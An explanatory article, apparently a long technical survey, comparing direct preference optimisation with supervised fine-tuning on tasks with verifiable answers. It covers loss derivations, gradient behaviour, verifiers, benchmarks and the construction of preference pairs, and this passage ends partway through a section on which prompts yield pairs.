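# Direct preference optimisation versus supervised fine-tuning on tasks with verifiable answers

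## Fine-tuning when the right answer can be checked

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model further after its initial training on large amounts of text. SFT raises the probability of a given target response. DPO takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed DPO for tasks such as dialogue and summarisation, where people judge which response is better (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In mathematics, programming, database querying and classification, a response is either right or wrong, so a program can often make that judgement. Developers can then produce large numbers of pairs without human judges. It is less clear how much DPO adds to SFT on such tasks, and published results include both large gains and losses.

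### Probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens:

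$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before position *t*. Such products shrink quickly, so researchers work with their logarithms, which are sums. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −21, or less than one chance in a billion. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and long responses usually have lower ones than short responses, even when no token is surprising.

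SFT needs a set of prompts with a target response for each. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on each token of the target response, averaged over the dataset. The loss formula does not include wrong responses. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the target's probability must lower the probability of alternatives, but the loss does not specify which ones.

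For a mathematics problem, the target can be the bare answer or a worked solution that ends in the answer. Reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer is called chain of thought. It helps because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so it can do a hard calculation in small steps. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 6 billion parameters to add numbers of up to five digits. With written steps it reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained only on sums and their answers.

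### Programs that check answers

A verifier is a program that labels a response correct or incorrect. The simplest kind compares the final answer with a reference. For classification it only has to match labels, but for mathematics it must also treat equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. The mathematics verifier in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the model's answer and compares it with the reference using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

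For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which check the program's output on inputs whose correct outputs are known. One exercise in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, is to write a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Given (3, 4, 5, 6) and (5, 7, 4, 10), it must return (4, 5). Many programming problems come without tests, and developers increasingly have models write the tests. For their reinforcement learning data, Ettinger and colleagues ran such tests against a model-written solution, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests it failed. This filter can fail to remove an error that the solution and its tests share.

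A model may be asked to write a database query, for example to find which customers placed an order in March. The verifier runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the rows they return. Two queries with quite different wording can both count as correct, and a wrong query can occasionally pass because it happens to return the right rows.

Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even passes only if every step follows from the rules. The other three kinds check only the outcome, so they accept a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. The drawback of proof checking is that a person or a model must first translate the problem into the formal language.

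A few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, recur in experiments on SFT and DPO.

| Benchmark | Problems | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems with two to eight calculation steps; 7,473 for training, 1,319 for testing | Final number |
| MATH | Problems from secondary-school competitions; MATH-500 is a subset of 500 | Final number or expression |
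| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems with release dates, so that testers can leave out those a model may have met in training | Unit tests |
| Bird | Questions in English about realistic databases, for which the model writes a query in the language SQL | Rows that the query returns |

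The usual score is pass@1, which *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines as the probability that a randomly sampled answer is correct. Testers estimate it by sampling several responses per problem and averaging. Ettinger and colleagues take 32 samples for each AIME problem and 10 for each LiveCodeBench problem. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses four per problem on AIME and MATH-500. With one sample per problem, each of the 30 AIME questions is worth 3.3 points, and even heavy sampling cannot remove the uncertainty from having so few questions. The related measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

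Scores on these tests have risen so fast that the same gain can mean very different things depending on the starting score. In the Olmo 3 report, the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter instruction model scores 49.2% on MATH and 4.6% on the 2024 AIME. Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model of the same size, scores 96.2% and 80.6%, so further training could raise its MATH score by at most 3.8 points.

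### Keeping the correct samples

Reference solutions are expensive, and SFT improves slowly as their number grows. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on the GSM8K training set. Accuracy rose to 35.9%, from 11.0% for the model before fine-tuning with eight worked examples in its prompt. Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, which was smaller for better models. Sampling new solutions to existing problems is easy, unlike inventing new problems, and a verifier can sort the solutions by whether their answers are correct.

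Zelikman and colleagues used this idea in their 2022 method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). They prompted a model with a handful of worked examples, had it write reasoning and an answer for every training question, and kept only the responses with the right answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on those responses, used the fine-tuned model to generate a new set, and repeated the loop until performance stopped improving. Because the method checks only the answers and not the reasoning steps, it assumes that reasoning which leads to a right answer tends to be better than reasoning which leads to a wrong one.

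A question that the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to the next round of the loop. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, keeping its reasoning if it ended in that answer, and deleting the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

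They also showed how the procedure relates to reinforcement learning, in which a model samples responses and training favours those with high reward. Each sample's contribution to the update is its reward times the direction that would make the sample more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, correct samples act as SFT targets and wrong samples contribute nothing.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the loop to a single round and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning, now often shortened to rejection fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K problem from the SFT model and removed those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. They kept one remaining solution for each distinct list of equations, added these to the reference solutions, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling samples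 from several models raised it to 49.3%.

Variety among the solutions explains most of this pattern. Leaving the duplicates in made little difference to accuracy, whereas pooling raised the number of distinct solutions per problem from about 5 to about 13. A strong model that trains on its own correct answers soon has few new solutions to learn from. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own samples (54.6% before, 54.5% after). On average, 89 of its 100 solutions per problem were correct, but they included fewer than three distinct ones.

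The method is nevertheless widely used for mathematical reasoning, according to *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), including in a version where a stronger teacher model supplies the samples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same kind of filtering to assemble about 800,000 training examples for its reasoning model R1.

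All these variants throw away the wrong answers. These were nearly half of what LLaMA-7B wrote on GSM8K, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that the share is often large on harder tasks. They argue that a model could learn to recognise typical errors from the differences between correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. SFT cannot use that information, but DPO, which appeared a few months before the work of Yuan and colleagues, can.

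### Preference pairs without preferences

DPO began as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on human judgements. In the standard method, developers start from an SFT model and have people compare pairs of its responses. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues considered this complex and often unstable. They showed that developers could optimise the same objective by training on the pairs with a single loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For each response, the loss uses the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Training raises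 the better response's ratio relative to the worse one's.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of generated text, at summarisation and at dialogue. Lambert recalls that DPO had little visible influence until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training) and released successful models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

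The DPO loss takes a prompt, a better response and a worse one, regardless of how the responses were ranked. Rejection fine-tuning already produces the necessary data, since any problem with one correct and one incorrect sample yields a pair. Hosseini and colleagues used such pairs to train a separate model to rank candidate solutions, which it did well. But when the same model wrote solutions, its accuracy began to fall after a small number of updates, so learning to recognise right answers is evidently different from learning to produce them.

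Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) in *Tülu 3*, is the other main way to use wrong answers. The model samples fresh responses throughout training, and a verifier's verdict on each one is the reward. *DéjàQ* (2026) defines this reward as 0 or 1, often with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. GRPO, a popular variant, compares each response with others to the same prompt. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct response scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Some versions rescale these differences. When all eight are right, or all wrong, the differences are zero and the prompt has no effect. Fresh sampling takes a lot of computation. For their 32-billion-parameter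 model, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much computation on generating responses as on the training itself. DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids this extra computation.

Developers who use all three methods usually run SFT first, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert and colleagues followed this order for Tülu 3, with about 940,000 prompts for SFT and 350,000 preference pairs for DPO. Ettinger and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3 Think, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that its DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs and its RLVR stage about 105,000 prompts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the SFT and DPO stages for a model with a different architecture. The DPO stage in these recipes does not depend on a verifier. For Tülu 3, a language model judged the responses. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one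 from a much smaller model. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about DPO on pairs labelled by an answer checker.

The order also varies. DeepSeek R1's training alternated SFT and reinforcement learning, and Lambert describes a shift in 2026 at several companies towards training specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one. When DPO is used, it normally follows SFT. This is partly by design, since Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference model whenever it is available. DPO therefore starts from a model already trained to imitate good answers, sometimes including thousands that it generated itself.

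## What each loss does with a right and a wrong answer

DPO usually follows SFT, so its contribution depends on what the model can learn from the rejected answers. When only two answers are possible, the rejected answer adds no information because the right answer already determines it. When the answer is a written solution or a program, a rejected response provides new information about a mistake. However, the DPO loss formula does not require the probability taken from that mistake to go to a correct answer.

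### Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer

For a prompt *x*, let *y*<sub>w</sub> be the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one (the letters stand for "wins" and "loses"). SFT uses only *y*<sub>w</sub>. Its loss is the negative log-probability of that response, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

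The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response.

The model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the target token has probability *p*, an SFT step raises its score in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose a solution should continue with "12", and the model gives 0.6 to "12", 0.3 to "14" and 0.1 to "10". The score changes are then proportional to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. At each position, SFT therefore already lowers the most likely wrong token's score the most, even though nobody has labelled that token as a mistake. It does this only along the target response, so the loss contains nothing about how a solution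 continues after a mistake.

A training set often has several correct solutions to the same problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of target responses and the model's own distribution. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. If the data contain four solutions to a problem equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.25, which makes the total probability of a correct response 1.

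### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) scores each response, and the model should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

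The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over responses sampled from the model. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference model, and beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

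The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*(*x*), makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Since *Z*(*x*) does not depend on the model being trained, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*. The optimal model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

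If a verifier gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, which increases as β decreases. A reference model that is right 30% of the time would reach 54% with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.2.

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

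$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt.

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers one response to another as a function of the difference in their rewards:

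$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward response has a probability of 0.88. Zeng and colleagues explain that these probabilities come from modelling a judge who perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response that seems better.

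Because only the difference matters, the unknown constant β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is β times the margin *m*. If Δ(*y*) is the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model, the margin is the chosen response's change minus the rejected response's:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

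Training begins with the model equal to the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability then rises by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 8. The margin is 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.31. The loss is also 0.31 if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 15.

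### Where a verifier departs from the derivation

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges sometimes disagree. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as predicting which response wins, and shows that the ideal prediction, β*m*, equals the log-odds of the preference. If 80% of judges favour one response, the ideal value is log 4, or about 1.4. A verifier that always returns the same verdict gives a preference probability of 1, so the ideal value is infinite.

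With rewards of 1 and 0, the objective from which DPO is derived has a finite optimum, such as the 98% in the example above. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 1 describes a judge who favours the correct response only 73% of the time. Pairs from a verifier always favour the correct response, which implies an infinite reward difference, so no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. Beta affects how quickly the loss flattens as the margin grows, but does not set a point at which the model should stop moving. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far it moves.

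In another respect, verifiers suit the model better than people do, because a verifier that judges each response separately cannot produce cyclic preferences. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error, because no assignment of one score per response can reproduce a cycle.

### What the DPO gradient pushes

Differentiating the DPO loss gives

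$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, the term for *y*<sub>w</sub> is the SFT push towards the chosen response, and the term for *y*<sub>l</sub> is the same kind of push, with equal weight, away from the rejected response. If both responses begin with the same tokens, the contributions of those tokens cancel exactly, so the direct contrast begins at the first token where the responses differ.

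The factor in front, β σ(−β*m*), sets the strength of the update. It is β/2 for every pair at the start. It approaches β if the model moves in the wrong direction, and zero as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.027 at a margin of 10 and to less than 0.001 at a margin of 50. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

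The reference model is frozen, so it adds no term to the brackets and influences training only through this factor. DPO has no separate term that pulls the model back towards the reference, and the pushes only weaken as a pair's margin grows.

### Two possible labels

Now suppose that the task is to answer "yes" or "no", and that the model gives the right label probability *p* and the wrong one 1 − *p*. The log-odds of the right label are *d* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero when the model is undecided and positive when it favours the right label, and *p* = σ(*d*). Let *d*<sub>ref</sub> be the same quantity for the reference model. The chosen response is the right label and the rejected response is the wrong one, so the losses reduce to functions of a single number:

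$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(d)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO, no reference}} = -\log \sigma(\beta d)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d - d_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

All three losses fall as *d* rises, so on any single example they all push *d* up. Turning labels into preference pairs also adds no information about the task, because anyone who knows that "yes" is right can write the pair "yes" over "no" without looking at the question.

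The losses differ in how strongly they push on each example. Differentiating with respect to *d* gives a strength of 1 − *p* for SFT, β σ(−β*d*) for DPO without a reference model, and β σ(−β(*d* − *d*<sub>ref</sub>)) for standard DPO. The table compares these strengths at the start of training, with β = 0.2, for an example the model confidently gets right and one it gets wrong.

| Loss | Right label has probability 0.99 | Right label has probability 0.30 |
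|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| DPO without a reference model | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only the comparison within a row matters, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row. SFT pushes 70 times harder on the mistake than on the example the model has learned. Standard DPO pushes equally hard on both, because every margin starts at zero whatever the model's initial answer. DPO's push also fades slowly. When it has raised the second example from 0.30 to 0.99, the example's weight has only halved, to 0.05.

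This does little for accuracy, because a label counts as correct whenever *d* is above zero, and pushing an example further when it is already at 0.99 does not change the answer. A positive margin does not guarantee a correct answer. For example, the margin is positive if the right label moves from 0.30 to 0.40, but the model still answers wrongly. Equal weighting could help if many of the apparent mistakes were errors in the labels, because SFT concentrates on those examples.

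### Accuracy and confidence

The formulas also predict how confident each method makes the model. Suppose the label is "yes" for 80% of questions of a certain kind, and nothing in the questions distinguishes them from the other 20%. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The loss for DPO without a reference model is lowest when β*d* equals log 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999 for "yes" when β = 0.2. If standard DPO starts from an SFT model that already gives the correct 0.8, the optimal probability is 0.9998. The model answers "yes" under all three methods, so accuracy is the same, but DPO makes it nearly certain of answers that are wrong 20% of the time.

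An experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fits this prediction. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, separately with SFT and with DPO on the same seven tasks. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages called BoolQ, accuracy was 89.33% after SFT and 89.17% after DPO. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, differed far more, at 0.013 after SFT and 0.105 after DPO. The original model was already overconfident, with an error of 0.149, which DPO reduced by about 30% and SFT by about 91%.

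On the three classification tasks with four or five possible answers, SFT had a larger lead, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. One possible reason is that a preference pair rules out only one wrong answer, while a label rules out all of them. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The paraphrase experiment

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested the two-label case. The task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (2019) and added a layer with two outputs, one per label. They treated the right label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They trained on 283,011 question pairs and measured accuracy on a development set of 40,430 others.

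| Training | Best accuracy on the development set (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

DPO without any SFT came within half a point of SFT, although developers normally consider SFT a necessary first step. Feng and Yang suggest that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one on this task. The algebra supports the stronger claim that the two signals contain the same information.

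The DPO loss printed in their paper omits the reference model. If their code follows the formula, they trained with −log σ(β*d*), which is the SFT loss with the log-odds multiplied by 0.2. A reference model would have made little difference to the DPO-only run, because the newly added output layer had not been trained on the task and its initial log-odds were close to arbitrary.

Adding DPO to SFT raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 questions. At an accuracy near 90%, one measurement on a set of this size has a standard error of 0.15 points. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of 0.21 points, which is larger than the gain. DPO alone trailed SFT by 0.41 points, about two standard errors of the difference. The 0.21 figure overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since all the models answered the same questions and probably agreed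 on most of them.

Sampling error does not include the variation between training runs, which Feng and Yang could not measure because they ran each setting once. They therefore describe the differences without calling them significant. Their search for a good value of β suggests that this variation is large enough to matter. One DPO run in that search used the same SFT checkpoint, β and learning rate as the headline run but reached 89.75%, which is 0.30 points lower and slightly below SFT alone, though the run may have been shorter. They also picked the best epoch of each run on the same development set that they used for the comparison, which favours whichever method has more epochs to choose from.

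Feng and Yang got a contrary result when they repeated the comparison with LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. DPO raised accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%, a gain of about 315 questions, which is well outside sampling error. The pairs still contained no new information, so the gain must have come from the optimisation, through the different weighting of examples, the additional training steps, or luck in a single run. Continuing SFT from the same LoRA checkpoint for the same number of steps would separate the first two explanations.

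In the same study, adding labels had many times the effect of changing the loss. SFT reached 78.7% with 2,830 training examples, 83.9% with 28,300 and 88.7% with the full set, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in data. On a two-label task, then, DPO can change how much weight training gives each example and how confident the model becomes. It may also help a run that SFT has not fully optimised, but it cannot supply knowledge that the labels lack.

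### Answers with many possible forms

When the answer is yes or no, the chosen response determines the rejected one, and their probabilities sum to one. Neither is true when the response is a solution or a program. A rejected solution to a word problem can contain information that the correct solution does not, such as that the model often forgets to convert minutes to hours. The two probabilities sum to less than one because many other responses are possible.

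Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the DPO loss as giving one equation for two unknowns. The loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and many pairs of probabilities have the same ratio. In their example, the reference model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and training aims for a ratio of 20 to 1. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this target, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005 (correcting a slip in the paper's arithmetic), which make the chosen response 20 times less likely than before training. With only two possible labels, the probabilities must also sum to one, which gives a second equation. The only solution for a ratio of 20 to 1 is then 0.952 and 0.048.

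*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses. In the only training pair, *y*<sub>1</sub> is preferred to *y*<sub>2</sub>, and *y*<sub>3</sub> does not appear in the data.

| | *y*<sub>1</sub> (chosen) | *y*<sub>2</sub> (rejected) | *y*<sub>3</sub> (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
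| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the probability of the chosen response has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, which alone would reduce the margin by log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. The probability of the rejected response has fallen to zero, so its log-probability is minus infinity, the margin is infinite and the DPO loss is zero. The SFT loss has risen from 1.20 for the reference model to 1.61, and would reach zero only if *y*<sub>1</sub> had a probability of 1. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that once the rejected response has zero probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whatever the probability of the chosen response.

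The example comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). In their version, the reference model never produces *y*<sub>3</sub>, but a model that produces it 90% of the time still has zero DPO loss. The original reinforcement learning objective rules this out because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero. More generally, Xu and colleagues proved that every model obtained by fitting a reward to the pairs and then optimising that reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that some models that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained this way.

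The derivation is correct, but it requires the reward equation to hold for all responses, and training enforces it only for the responses in the pairs. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces this gap to an oversimplified form of the penalty for leaving the reference model, and shows that the complete form, which also covers responses outside the pairs, removes the ambiguity. Computing the complete penalty exactly takes too much compute for a language model, so the method approximates it. A simpler remedy is to add a likelihood term, which is an SFT loss on the chosen response, to the DPO loss. This term is high for the model in the middle row.

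The three-response example shows an outcome that the DPO loss permits, but training may not produce it. If a model stored a separate score for each response, the DPO gradient would raise the score of *y*<sub>1</sub>, lower that of *y*<sub>2</sub> by the same amount and leave that of *y*<sub>3</sub> unchanged. Raising the first score by 2 and lowering the second by 2 would change the reference probabilities to 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18, and further training would move the probability of *y*<sub>1</sub> towards 1, as SFT does. A real language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so lowering the probability of a rejected solution can also lower that of a chosen solution with similar wording. Whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely therefore has to be measured, and several experiments have found that it becomes less likely.

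### When the unmentioned response is also correct

Yin and colleagues argue from their example that SFT is sufficient where a program can verify the best answer, as with code that must pass its tests, and that DPO adds little there and may do harm. DPO should help where there may be a better answer than the chosen one, as with the speed of a program, because probability can then move to a better response that nobody has written down.

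This division is too sharp, because a problem with a checkable answer can have many correct responses, such as the thousands of different programs that pass the same tests. If *y*<sub>3</sub> is a correct program, accuracy rises from 80% for the reference model in the table to 100% for the model with zero DPO loss, even though the chosen program has become less likely. If *y*<sub>3</sub> is wrong, accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. More generally, let *y*<sub>3</sub> stand for all the responses outside the pair, and let *q* be the share of their probability that belongs to correct ones. Accuracy is 0.3 + 0.5*q* before training and, if *q* stays the same, 0.2 + 0.8*q* afterwards, so it rises whenever *q* is above one third.

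Removing a common mistake can thus help a model whose other responses are mostly correct and hurt one whose other responses are mostly wrong. This is a reason to run DPO after SFT and to draw the rejected responses from the model's own frequent errors. The pair contains no information about *q*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets that information by sampling. If a model produced *y*<sub>3</sub> 80% of the time, the verifier would soon check it and training would reinforce or suppress it depending on the result, whereas DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such check.

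## Building preference pairs with an answer checker

A verifier can label responses, but developers still have to decide where the responses come from and which ones to pair. Some prompts yield no pairs, and the verifier's mistakes end up in the training data.

### The standard procedure

The inputs are a model, a verifier and a set of prompts with known answers or tests. For each prompt, a typical recipe runs as follows:

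1. Sample *N* responses from the model.
2. Extract the final answer or the program from each response.
3. Check each one with the verifier.
4. Remove duplicates, and responses that are too long or break off before the end.
5. Sort the rest into a correct and an incorrect group, and skip the prompt if either group is empty.
6. Pair correct responses with incorrect ones, up to a cap of *K* pairs per prompt.

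In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied an early version of this method to Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat (2023). They sampled 30 responses to each GSM8K training problem and made 10 pairs from them, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round from about 7,500 problems.

Other recipes are much smaller. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) took eight samples per programming problem and kept one random pair for each problem, about 3,000 pairs in total. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions on a computer screen from images taken before and after each action. It uses five samples per input and at most two rejected responses. Its 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs contributed none. Training on sets of this size takes little compute. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented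 DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), a run over roughly 10,000 pairs took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

One GSM8K question concerns Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The answer, her total for the two months, is 72. Suppose a model writes these eight responses, and the verifier compares the final answer with "72" character by character:

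| | Response | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24, and 48 + 24 = 72 | 72 | Correct |
| 2 | 48 × 1.5 = 72 | 72 | Correct |
| 3 | Same text as response 1 | 72 | Duplicate, removed |
| 4 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24 | 24 | Incorrect |
| 5 | 48 × 2 = 96, and 48 + 96 = 144 | 144 | Incorrect |
| 6 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24, and 48 + 24 = 62 | 62 | Incorrect |
| 7 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24, and 48 + 24 = 72 | seventy-two | Incorrect |
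| 8 | Restates the question until it runs out of space | None | Cut off, removed |

Responses 1 and 2 form the correct group and responses 4 to 7 the incorrect one. Pairing 1 with 4 is useful because both begin by working out 24, so those tokens cancel in the DPO gradient and training pushes the model to add April's sales instead of stopping. Pairing 2 with 5 trains the model not to double when it should halve. Pairing 1 with 7 would only teach the model to write numbers in digits, because response 7 is right but the verifier marked it wrong.

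### Which prompts survive

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *N* responses are correct with probability *p*<sup>N</sup> and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

If developers add the reference solution to the correct group, one wrong response is enough to form a pair, and the chance of forming one rises to 1 − *p*<sup>N</sup>.

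| Solve rate *p* | *N* = 8 | *N* = 30 | *N* = 8 with reference solution added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

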